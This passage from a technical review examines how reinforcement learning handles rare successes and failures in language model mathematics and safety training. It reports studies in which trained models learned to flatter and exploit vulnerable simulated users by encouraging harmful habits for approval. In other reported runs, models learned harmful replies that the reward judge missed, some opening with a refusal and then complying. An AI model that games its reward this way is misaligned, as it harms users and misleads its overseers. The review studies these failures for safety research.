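| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% / 23.8% | 14.3% / 38.9% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% / 25.1% | 14.0% / 36.4% |

Adding easy problems to ordinary training sped up progress at first, but performance on the hard problems then plateaued lower than when the model trained on the hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference.

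Some of the damage may simply come from less practice on the hard problems. The paper lists a single training length of 1,000 steps. If every run had that length, adding 256 easy problems cut practice on the hard ones by about half, and adding 1,000 cut it to about a fifth. Less practice could explain why success on single attempts fell from 8.2% to 2.2% when the number of easy problems rose from 256 to about 1,000, while the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at about a quarter. It explains the levelling off less easily, since less practice should slow learning rather than stop it. The model also did better with the guided copies, even though they took up half of the hard-problem training.

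A smaller experiment used one easy and one hard problem. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it often got no reward until it succeeded once by chance, and then it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem substantially slowed learning on the hard one, though the model mastered the easy one almost at once. The related and unrelated easy problems were equally difficult for the model, so difficulty can't explain their different effects on learning the hard one.

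The paper contradicts itself on whether training on a related easy problem helps. According to the main text, it slightly sped up learning on the hard problem, but according to a figure caption, the model needed many more steps than when training on the hard problem alone. Qu and colleagues judged relatedness by the similarity of the problems' text embeddings. They inferred interference from the learning curves without comparing gradients, and a result from one hard problem may not generalise.

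An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, describes a similar pattern in a longer mixed run. The share of problems that the model failed in all 16 attempts first fell and then rose. After about step 150, the model could no longer solve some problems that it had solved before training, while the share it solved every time kept growing. Ray interference predicts this pattern, but ordinary forgetting would look much the same.

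### How guided prefixes help

To build the guided copies, Qu and colleagues take a correct solution, usually written by a person, and find the shortest prefix from which the model solves the problem at least once. They put this prefix in the prompt with an instruction to continue from it. The model trains on equal numbers of guided and ordinary copies of the hard problems. It is never trained to reproduce the prefix, so it learns only from text it generated itself.

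Guidance raises the success rate on the guided copy above zero, which restores the gradient. This is of little use if the model learns to solve the problem only with help. Qu and colleagues think the skill carries over to unguided problems because the model tends to restate and revisit the prefix while reasoning, and so follows lines of thought it could also have reached by itself. When they told the model not to repeat or refer to the prefix, it did better on guided problems and worse on unguided ones, as this explanation predicts.

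Several of the more obvious fixes failed. Rewarding the model for less predictable tokens made its output increasingly random without solving more of the hard problems. Rewarding it for at least one success among several attempts didn't help either, since that reward is also zero when every attempt fails. After supervised fine-tuning on the full written solutions, the model solved the hard problems in only 2.0% of attempts. Supervision completely fixes the problem in the bandit, but there the right answer is one of the policy's own two actions. A human proof may be in a style so different from the model's that learning to imitate it disrupts the model's reasoning.

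### Correct solutions that become less likely

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tried to measure interference between mathematics problems more directly. Computing gradient products for every pair of problems would have cost too much, so they measured how each update changed the model's confidence in stored solutions. If training on problem $x$ with solution $y$ has advantage $A$, a small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of another solution $y'$ to another problem $x'$ by approximately

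$$\eta\, A(x,y)\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

A drop in the log-probability of a correct solution therefore indicates that the update interfered with it. The stored solutions came from the model before training, four per training problem.

During 500 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updates increasingly lowered the log-probability of the correct stored solutions. Single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks rose, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below its starting value after about 300 steps. The model improved on problems whose correct solutions it already gave a high probability, and tended to get worse on the others. The interference was stronger in the 7-billion-parameter version. In Anthropic's reward models, interference was weaker in larger models, but those models learned from stored comparisons rather than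 their own samples.

A stored solution can become less likely without the model getting worse at the problem, because a policy that settles on one of several correct methods gives less probability to the others. Nguyen and colleagues support their case with a strong correlation between this measure and changes in the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. But they calculated it over pairs of checkpoints from training, and two quantities that both decline during training will correlate even if neither causes the other.

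In one of their examples, the Qwen models initially solved some problems by writing Python code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Language worked better on the training problems, and by the end of training the models used it almost exclusively. On Minerva, a benchmark where code had worked better, the share of problems they solved at least once in many attempts fell.

Their remedy, SELF, trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, so that problems it already solves don't dominate the updates. SELF also adds a supervised penalty for forgetting what the original model would have written. The table compares SELF with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It gives single-attempt accuracy, then the percentage of problems solved at least once in 102 to 256 attempts.

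| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.9 / 81.8 | 28.0 / 84.8 | 25.8 / 89.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.0 / 67.6 | 14.1 / 58.6 | 14.6 / 72.0 |
| MATH-500 | 59.7 / 96.0 | 80.4 / 92.8 | 79.8 / 97.8 |
| Minerva | 11.6 / 66.9 | 29.4 / 60.7 | 30.4 / 71.7 |

SELF kept nearly all of GRPO's gain on single attempts, and on every benchmark it solved more problems when allowed many attempts. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so the 13-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to four problems. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SELF stayed slightly below the untrained model on two of the four benchmarks when it had many attempts.

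These results don't show that problem selection was responsible, because SELF also adds the penalty against forgetting, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test the two separately. The penalty alone could preserve many of the original model's solutions. Selection also can't produce a gradient for a problem the model never solves, so SELF protects rare successes but doesn't create new ones. POPE's guided copies do create them, but someone has to supply a partial solution.

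### Whether this happens in safety training

No published study appears to have measured ray interference between helpfulness and harmlessness, but such a study could easily have gone unnoticed because the work on language models is recent and scattered across several fields. For now, the argument that ray interference affects safety training depends on whether interference and coupling are both present in that training.

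There is some evidence of interference, but the interference is much weaker than in the bandit. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of only −0.16 with safety training, even for data that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed reward models did worse than single-goal ones, but they learned from stored comparisons, so coupling through sampling did not contribute to the gap.

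A weak conflict can still matter when success is rare. Suppose the cosine is −0.05, the directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are equally long, and the policy succeeds half the time on ordinary requests. By the condition above, the success rate on a safety objective with the bandit's on-policy coupling would fall only if it were below about 1.3%. A modern assistant succeeds at most safety behaviours far more often than that. Only cases the policy almost never handles well would be at risk, and even their success rates would fall slowly.

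Refusing is usually not such a case, because a policy can refuse almost any request in a few words. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that when a model was trained by reinforcement learning only on harmful prompts, its safety reward soon stopped rising because it was already high. Its responses also became very short, whereas in mathematics better performance had come with longer ones. Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, reduced unnecessary refusals without making the model less safe. Mixing the two kinds of prompt therefore helped in that experiment, unlike mixing easy and hard mathematics problems.

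If refusal is easy to sample, training may favour harmlessness at the expense of the careful "hostage negotiator" reply that Anthropic's researchers hoped for in 2022. A policy that earns a good score from flat refusals will sample the careful reply less and less often, much as the Qwen models stopped writing code. The parallel with Qwen is only an inference. Anthropic's comparisons also rewarded evasion, which would produce the same behaviour without any interference.

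A model that starts out safe can also lose ground in the bandit, because $J(1-J)$ is small near 1 as well as near 0. With refusals of harmful requests at 0.98 and answers to harmless ones at 0.5, the refusal rate falls at about 0.004 per unit of time. It can't fall below about 0.85, because by then the policy fails often enough to produce a strong corrective gradient. The exact floor depends on the bandit's cosine of −1/2, but the contrast with a rare success should hold more widely. A policy that usually refuses can learn from its occasional lapses as long as harmful prompts stay in the training mix, whereas one that never gives a careful reply has no such reply to reinforce.

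Graded rewards may weaken the coupling. For a given prompt, the length of the policy gradient is limited by how much the reward varies between samples:

$$\|\nabla J\| \le \text{SD}(R)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2}$$

When the reward is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{J(1-J)}$, where $J$ is the success rate, so it approaches zero as success becomes rare. A reward model rarely gives two replies the same score, so the policy can still learn from the differences between poor replies. This helps if a series of slightly better replies leads from a flat refusal to a careful answer. If the replies in between score worse than the refusal, the policy will keep refusing, just as it would with 0-or-1 rewards.

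*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* uses a single reward for both safety and helpfulness instead of adding separate rewards for each. Ray interference could still occur between kinds of request, since each kind has its own success rate. For example, answers to questions about household chemicals could improve while answers to questions about viruses stall, and the average score would not reveal the stall.

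A learned multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, works against winner-take-all dynamics by increasing the weight on harmlessness while the policy is over its limit. In the worked bandit case, $J_2$ starts to grow once its weight exceeds about 2.6. If $J_2$ were 0.001, the weight would have to exceed about 125. A weight that large would also amplify the noise in the few successes the policy sampled, and a batch with no successes would still contribute nothing.

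Shen's experiment with spending limits comes closest to showing coupling in a safety task, because the penalty was much less effective on a policy that had already learned to overspend. By then the policy may have produced too few compliant runs to learn from quickly. Shen did not track gradients or individual skills, so this is only a possible explanation.

The bandit ablation suggests a test in which researchers could train four versions of one assistant on the same prompts. Each version would use either one shared set of weights or a separate adapter for each kind of request, and would train on either fresh samples or a fixed set of responses. Throughout training, researchers would separately score responses to ordinary requests, clearly harmful requests, and requests that call for a careful partial answer. If ray interference matters, scores on the third kind should stall while the others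 improve, mainly in the version with shared weights and fresh samples. If they stall with separate adapters too, the main problem is that the policy hardly ever samples careful partial answers.

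## What the learner receives from rare safety cases

Even without interference, a policy can learn only from the responses it samples and the scores they get. Three things can be rare in a safety case, and each causes a different problem.

A safety case can be rare because its prompt is rare. For example, someone asking about a spreadsheet formula might mention that they plan to hurt a colleague. The policy may handle such messages well half the time, but few of them appear in training.

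If a policy refuses to explain bomb-making 9,999 times out of 10,000, on-policy sampling will rarely produce a harmful answer to penalize during training. A million such requests would still result in about 100 harmful answers.

The right response may be rare among the policy's samples, like the "hostage negotiator" reply that Anthropic's researchers wanted in 2022. Almost all of the samples are then poor, so training has few successes to reinforce.

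### How often a group carries a signal

Suppose a checker gives each response a reward of 0 or 1, and GRPO samples $n$ responses to each prompt. Let $q$ be the probability of the rarer outcome, whether that is success or failure. The group teaches the policy nothing if all its rewards are equal, so it carries a signal with probability

$$S = 1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$$

Suppose one kind of prompt makes up a share $p = 0.001$ of the training prompts, and each step uses 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each. A prompt of this kind then appears about once every two steps.

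| Probability of the rarer outcome, $q$ | Chance that a group carries a signal | Steps between informative groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 120 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 1,200 |

At $q = 0.01$, a run of 1,000 steps would contain about 76 informative groups. At $q = 0.0001$, it would contain 0.8 on average, with a 44% chance of none.

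When $q$ is small, $S$ is roughly $nq$, so the number of informative groups is roughly proportional to $p \times n \times q$. Making the prompt ten times rarer therefore reduces this number about as much as making the response ten times rarer.

GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response out of 16 fails, the failure gets an advantage of about −3.9 and each success gets about +0.26. Without the division, the failure would get −0.94, so the division makes the update about four times as large. In general, when one of $n$ responses differs from the rest, its advantage has magnitude $\sqrt{n-1}$ and the others have magnitude $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. But the factor doesn't depend on how often such a group appears, whether every 13 steps or every 1,200.

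Rare failures and rare successes give equally few signals at the start, but learning from failures slows down because punishing harm makes it rarer. In the bandit from the previous section, with the other objective already learned, a small failure rate $a$ falls at a rate of about $2a^2$. Getting from 1% to 0.1% takes about 450 units of time, and getting from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 4,500. A small success rate grows by the same rule with the sign reversed, so its growth speeds up as successes become more common.

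### What changes when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes rewards of 0 or 1, no learned baseline and no help from similar prompts. It also assumes that every prompt of one kind has the same $q$.

Graded rewards can provide a training signal even when all 16 responses in a group are refusals, but only about which refusal is best. Ties can still be common. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt. For harmful prompts, the reward came from Jev, a commercial judge model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. When the team rounded this probability to 0 or 1, 92% of the groups on harmful prompts had eight identical rewards. With the unrounded probability, 70% to 75% still did, perhaps because Jev gives near-identical refusals the same score.

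Early in training, in the groups that carried a signal, the unrounded rewards had a standard deviation of only about 0.06, compared with 0.41 for the rounded rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale, so a trivial gap between two acceptable refusals can produce as large an update as the gap between a refusal and a bomb recipe.

The same runs suggest that $q$ varies widely between prompts. If every harmful prompt had the same failure rate, ties in 92% of groups would imply a rate of about 1%. Yet a separate judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled 12% to 20% of the responses in the rounded-reward runs as harmful. The two judges disagreed on some responses, but more likely the policy failed nearly every time on some prompts and almost never on the others. An average failure rate can therefore greatly overstate how much signal training will get.

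With a learned baseline, as in PPO, a group of responses can affect training even when they all receive the same reward. If the baseline predicts 0.01 and all 16 responses fail, each gets an advantage of −0.01, and training makes them slightly less likely. The probability they lose goes mostly to the most likely alternatives, which for a policy that always refuses are other refusals. The baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so it can't provide information about a response the policy never sampled.

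Transfer between prompts can help much more. If the policy learns the same lesson from 100 equally common kinds of prompt, $p$ is effectively 0.1 and the wait at $q = 0.0001$ falls from 1,200 steps to about 12. How far lessons transfer is an empirical question, and training on one prompt doesn't always improve the policy's response to another that looks similar to a person.

### How rare harmful outputs are

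Ordinary safety tests sample one or a few responses per prompt, so they can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. For each request, they took a single greedy response, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 responses.

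| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which responses were harmful, and even a very accurate judge will make some mistakes in 10,000 samples. One false alarm per 7,400 harmless responses would produce the whole 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge raises fewer false alarms than that, at least on Olmo's refusals.

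If a request gets a harmful response once in 10,000 samples, GRPO with 16 rollouts per visit would need about 600 visits to the prompt to expect one harmful response. Lee and colleagues visited each prompt at most once in their runs. Direct training on such failures is hopeless unless failures on different prompts have a lot in common.

Measuring them is easier. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws responses from a less safe model $\mu$ and corrects for the difference. If $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ responses is

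$$\hat q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

A harmful response that is 1,000 times more likely under $\mu$ than under the policy gets a correction weight of 1/1,000. The team builds $\mu$ by adding a vector to the policy's activations that makes it more likely to comply. To keep the correction weights from varying too much, they can also mix in the original model's predictions or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

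They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate harmful-response probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would include no harmful response about 95% of the time. They also found that ordinary rewording of a request can change this probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence of a low probability for another.

Other research concerns rare inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies how often a random input would make a model produce a given token. The model always picks the most likely next token, so all the randomness is in the prompt. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated such probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

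Searching for inputs that trigger the rarest tokens often finds none, which gives a probability estimate of zero. Another method works on the model's internal activations and splits one rare event into a series of common ones. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the estimate, so 30 rounds that each keep half would give a probability of about 1 in a billion.

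Which estimator is best depends on how much each kind of error matters. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, the new method did better in models with one and four layers, and about as well in one with two. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, as someone looking for catastrophic failures might. These results concern single tokens in tiny models, which is far from estimating how often a strange prompt will make an assistant dangerous.

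### When rarity protects the policy

The discussion so far has assumed that the reward is correct, which makes rarity a problem. If the reward favors harmful responses, rarity can help, because a policy that seldom samples them will seldom learn them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied this with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*.

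Each model was trained with GRPO to please simulated users. Half the users wanted sound advice or a balanced answer. The other half were "gameable", meaning they would reward a response that was bad for them. One gameable user, an aspiring fashion model, asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and a trained policy replies, "I think you'd be a fool not to try". A language model simulated each user and scored each response for satisfaction. Another model scored how far the response encouraged the harmful behaviour or, in the political environment, took the user's side.

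The measure of exploitation was the largest gap during training between the scores for gameable users and other users. The right-hand column shows this gap's rank correlation with model size across the 11 models.

| Environment | What gameable users want | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Encouragement to continue a harmful habit | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | Approval for starting one | +0.81 |
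| Political QA | Agreement with their politics | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited users less when acting as therapists and more when acting as general assistants. The political result is the least robust, since leaving out a single model could reduce the correlation to 0.12.

To find out why the direction reversed, the team changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. To bring the correlation close to the one in Therapy Talk, the team also had to describe gameable users as vulnerable in the prompt and remove the differences in writing style between the two groups of users. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting from a user's tone that approval will earn a high score.

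Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection in Therapy Talk to safety training, which makes harmful responses unlikely and so keeps them out of the rollouts. To test this, they used the same setup to train two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had not been through safety training. Chat models of that size showed little or no exploitation, but both base models learned to exploit users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so size alone doesn't explain the protection.

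It is less clear whether the more capable models resisted learning to exploit users in some environments because harmful responses were rare. Within each model family, the more capable models generally assigned harmful responses a lower probability before training, in nearly every environment. If rarity were the main protection, these models should also have resisted in Action Advice and Political QA, but there they exploited users more than the less capable models did.

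The researchers also found that a model's first 100 responses in each environment didn't reliably predict how much it would later exploit users. They take this as a sign that the vulnerability lies deeper than the initial responses. A simpler explanation is that 100 responses are too few. A harmful response with a probability of 0.5% would be absent from 100 samples about 60% of the time. Each training run sampled 3,000 responses, about half of them for gameable users, so such a response would appear seven or eight times on average.

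The paper claims that off-policy training loses this protection, but it doesn't report an off-policy run. It relies on a comparison with an earlier study by Williams and colleagues, which supplied the original environments and found that harmful behaviour emerged reliably. That study sampled 160 conversations per round, one for each prompt, and trained only on the ten best and the ten worst. These were also the policy's own samples, so the two studies differ in how they selected and weighted them.

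Selecting extremes gives rare responses more influence. If 1% of conversations contain a harmful response that users love, a pool of 160 has an 80% chance of containing at least one, and that one response could make up a tenth of the positive examples. GRPO can also reinforce rare responses, although Eshuijs and colleagues argue that it can reinforce only what the model generates consistently. A set of 160 GRPO rollouts is just as likely to contain the harmful response, and a lone high scorer in a group of five can get an advantage of about 2. GRPO probably still gives the response less weight than selection from a large pool does. Training the same models on the same prompts with both methods would show how much the difference matters.

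### Rarity and forgetting

Learning only from its own samples may also help a policy keep its other abilities. Suppose the policy gives good responses with probability $q$. The smallest change that makes every response good is to remove the bad ones and leave the good ones in their present proportions. The distance between the new policy and the old one, measured by KL divergence, is then

$$\log\frac{1}{q}$$

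This distance is 0.7 for $q = 0.5$ and 9.2 for $q = 0.0001$. Supervised training on a single written answer can move the policy much further. If the answer has 200 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.1, learning to produce that exact text every time moves the policy a distance of about 460.

Real training doesn't necessarily find the smallest change, and how far the policy moves on one prompt doesn't determine how much it forgets elsewhere. But the argument fits what Xie and colleagues found: safety examples did less damage to reasoning when the model had rewritten them in its own words. Those examples were still supervised targets, so the benefit came from the text's resemblance to the model's own samples and didn't require reinforcement learning.

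On-policy training can still lose behaviors that are already rare, as Nguyen and colleagues found with solutions that appeared only once in many attempts. A policy that loses only its rare behaviors could look stable on every benchmark that samples one response per question.

### Correct samples that don't help

A policy can sample a good response without learning from it. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026; not the Chen of RACO) studied mathematics problems that three small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. They trained each model three times with GRPO and counted a problem as unlearned if the model sampled correct answers during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end.

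| Model | No correct answer sampled | Correct answers sampled, not learned | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5% | 30.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 21.9% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2% | 16.7% | 14.2% |

The first column includes any problem that had no correct answer in at least one of the three runs. The other two columns include only problems with the same result in all three runs, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

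Chen and colleagues tested in several ways whether having few correct samples explains the middle column. The gap between learned and unlearned problems remained when they sampled four times as many responses and reused earlier correct ones, so that every problem had one correct response and seven wrong ones in each update. It also remained when they fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter model on correct solutions from a larger one. Training on the unlearned problems alone with groups of 64 brought no meaningful improvement, and loosening the limits on how far each update can move the policy made no difference.

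They then compared gradients. Correct responses to unlearned problems had gradients with unusually low cosine similarity to those from other problems, so learning the other problems helped little with the unlearned ones. Even near-copies of a problem with different numbers often had quite different gradients. The model learned to solve simpler parts of the unlearned problems, but this hardly helped it solve the whole problem. Within a group, correct and wrong responses had similar gradients, so the researchers found no sign that the two were cancelling each other through interference.

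Many of the correct responses were correct by luck. GPT-5-mini scored their reasoning lower than the reasoning on problems that the models did learn. In one response, the model called a three-dimensional region a square, multiplied its area by an arbitrary factor and got the right volume. Making such a response more likely teaches the model little it could reuse.

Training on lucky answers can also make a model worse. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on one problem at a time. Problems that the model had failed in all of its first eight attempts had very unpredictable effects, and many made it worse at other problems. Some rewarded responses stated the right number without any reasoning. A single lucky answer in a group gets the large advantage meant to reinforce rare successes.

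Chen and colleagues suspect that the models represent the unlearned problems badly, and that this has to be fixed before reinforcement learning. They found that models with an extra stage of pretraining on mathematics had higher gradient cosines on hard problems, but they didn't test whether those models later learned the problems. They studied only mathematics, in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

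Safety training could have a similar problem. A policy might refuse a disguised request for a poison only because the request contained an odd word, and the reward would reinforce that refusal as strongly as one based on recognising the danger. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

### Harm that the judge passes

More samples also won't help if the judge scores them wrongly. When Lee and colleagues tested Jev on responses that people had labelled, it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones as safe and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two open safety classifiers missed about half of the same 30. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have missed about three.

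Such misses are systematic, and the policy can learn to produce them, whereas random misses would only make informative groups 11% less common. Suppose a group contains eight harmful responses, and the judge catches seven and passes one. With rewards of 0 and 1, the one it passes gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a rare good response would.

The team tracked this during training, using Qwen3Guard to identify harmful responses. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 in two runs with each reward. Both columns are percentages of all responses to harmful prompts.

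| Reward from Jev | Harmful | Harmful, and confidently passed by Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Rounded to 0 or 1, run 1 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
| Rounded to 0 or 1, run 2 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 2.00 → 3.74 |

With the unrounded probability, all harm became less common, but the harm that Jev missed declined more slowly, so it made up a growing share of the remaining harm. With rounding, the missed harm increased. This increase would not have shown up on HarmBench, a standard benchmark, where successful attacks fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% in both rounded runs.

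The reference judges also miss some unsafe responses. In runs that used another classifier, WildGuard, as the reward, many responses late in training began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. A second reference judge flagged 310 late responses that WildGuard had passed with high confidence, and Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of them as unsafe.

Automatic judges can also exaggerate the problem. People reviewed 60 responses that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and their final labels marked only 13% as harmful. The two reviewers often disagreed, so many of these responses were probably borderline. Across the whole review, Jev confidently passed ten responses that the final labels marked as harmful, so sending only its uncertain cases to a better judge wouldn't have caught them. The strongest language models that the team tried caught only one of the ten.

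### When scarcity is the bottleneck

A shortage of prompts is the easiest scarcity to diagnose, because a developer can count the prompts. If the policy gives both good and bad responses to a kind of prompt and the reward distinguishes them, the number of prompts is probably what limits learning.

The developer can check for rare responses before training by sampling a few thousand replies to a small set of prompts and having people read the best ones. If no reply is good, training has nothing to reinforce, and modestly increasing the number of rollouts won't change that. At $q = 0.0001$, increasing rollouts from 16 to 64 raises the chance of an informative group from 0.16% to only 0.64%. The mathematics problems for which the models never sampled a correct answer were in this position, as were those that POPE solved with guided prefixes.

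If good replies turn up occasionally, the developer can train briefly with extra copies of them. If the policy then gives good replies more often, including to similar prompts that weren't in the training data, the problem was that good replies were too rare. If nothing improves, the good replies may have been lucky, or the model may not represent the situation well enough to generalise from them. If people and the reward model disagree about which replies are good, the developer should fix the reward first, since extra samples would only teach the policy the reward model's mistakes faster.

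Rare failures need a different standard because on-policy training loses its signal as they disappear. The acceptable failure rate depends on how many people will use the assistant and how bad each failure would be. A rate of 1 in 10,000 may be tolerable for rude replies but not for working instructions for a nerve agent. For the nerve agent instructions, the policy's own samples will contain too few failures to learn from long before the policy is safe enough.

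## Getting rare safety cases into training

The number of groups that provide a training signal on a rare safety case is roughly proportional to the prompt's share of training, the number of rollouts per prompt, and the probability of the rarer outcome. Developers can raise any of these, or change the objective so that the few bad outcomes count for more. Each change has a drawback, most often more refusals of harmless requests.

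### More prompts of the right kind

The prompt's share is the easiest to change. Developers can hire red-teamers, have a model write new prompts, or repeat existing ones. In a run of 1,000 steps with 512 prompts each, a category that makes up 0.1% of the prompts appears 512 times. Raising its share to 5% increases that to 25,600. If the policy fails on these prompts once in 10,000 responses and each prompt gets 16 rollouts, the expected number of informative groups rises from 0.8 to 41.

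The other prompts fall from 99.9% of the run to 95%, so each other category loses about 4.9% of its samples. The developer could avoid this by making the run 5.2% longer. That is a small increase for one category, but ten categories raised this way would take up half the run and cut the samples from every other category by about half.

Oversampling also changes what the policy is training for. To keep the intended objective, the developer multiplies each category's gradient by its intended share divided by its sampled share:

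$$w_c = \frac{p_c}{p'_c}$$

Here the weight is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 for the rare category and about 1.05 for the rest. These weights keep the average update the same as before. The rare category's contribution is less noisy, because it averages over 50 times as many samples, but it is no larger on average. A developer who wants the policy to learn the category faster has to give it more weight than its share of traffic. That may well be justified, since how often a request such as one for nerve agent instructions appears in traffic is a poor measure of its importance.

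Leaving the weights out altogether encourages over-refusal. Suppose 1% of the people who ask a certain question mean harm, and the model should answer as long as fewer than 5% do. If the developer oversamples the harmful version 50-fold, about a third of the examples of that question in training are harmful, and refusing becomes the better choice there. The model then refuses real users who ask it, even though 99% of them mean well.

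Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of training on the hardest prompts. They took 5,000 disguised harmful requests, sampled 64 responses to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had three classifiers vote on which responses were harmful. They kept the 2,388 requests with at least one harmful and one safe response, then fine-tuned the model on the half it failed most often, using one of its own safe responses as the target for each request. Other versions used a random half, or alternated the harmful requests with an equal number of harmless lookalikes. They repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each entry gives, in order, the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded, the share of harmless lookalikes refused, and the share of plainly harmless requests refused.

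| Training prompts | Llama 8B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 / 22.4 / 4.5% | 20.1 / 14.3 / 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1 / 83.8 / 32.0% | 1.1 / 90.0 / 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1 / 78.6 / 35.7% | 0.9 / 91.4 / 43.5% |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1 / 49.0 / 14.3% | 3.4 / 66.2 / 19.0% |
| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9 / 30.0 / 16.7% | 6.8 / 52.4 / 13.7% |

Training on harmful requests alone made both models refuse almost any prompt that looked like an attack, even a harmless one. Fine-tuning the larger model on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals of these harmless lookalikes only to 32.4%, so most of the increase came from the harmful requests. Using the model's own responses as targets didn't prevent these unnecessary refusals, although Xie and colleagues found that similar rewriting of targets protects reasoning.

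The mixed versions also let more attacks through, so Gupta and colleagues are wrong to call them strictly better trade-offs. When the mix included lookalikes, choosing the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half likewise made the models safer but led them to refuse more lookalikes. Choosing harder prompts seems mostly to have moved the models along the trade-off between blocking attacks and answering lookalikes.

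More safety data can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples during fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Better safety generally came with more over-refusal. But increasing the share of examples from BeaverTails reduced safety, and with another dataset, Aegis, a few examples helped a great deal but adding more sometimes did harm. *DataRx* suggests that noisy examples caused the problem with BeaverTails and narrow coverage caused it with Aegis. Narrow coverage is a particular risk for rare cases. Repeating 100 prompts 50 times gives as many samples as 5,000 different prompts, but the model learns much less about the category. A developer can test for this by keeping whole subcategories out of training and measuring the model's performance on them.

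The totals laboratories publish, such as the comparison counts in *Constitutional AI*, don't show how much training a rare case received. To work that out, an outsider would need the number of distinct prompts in its category, the share of sampling they received, the number of rollouts per prompt and any reweighting.

### More informative groups

Some methods for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers move rollouts between prompts while keeping the total fixed. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, predict how often the policy will succeed on each prompt and divide the rollouts so as to minimise the variance of the gradient. (This is not the team behind SELF.)

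In the simplest version of this idea, a prompt with $n$ rollouts whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$ adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the variance, and the total variance is lowest when each prompt gets rollouts in proportion to its $\sigma$. The table compares three ways of dividing 32 rollouts between two prompts, one where the policy succeeds half the time and one where it succeeds 1% of the time.

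| Rollouts for the common / rare success | Chance of a signal, common | Chance of a signal, rare |
|---|---|---|
| 16 / 16 | almost 100% | 15% |
| 27 / 5 (proportional to $\sigma$) | almost 100% | 5% |
| 6 / 26 | 97% | 23% |

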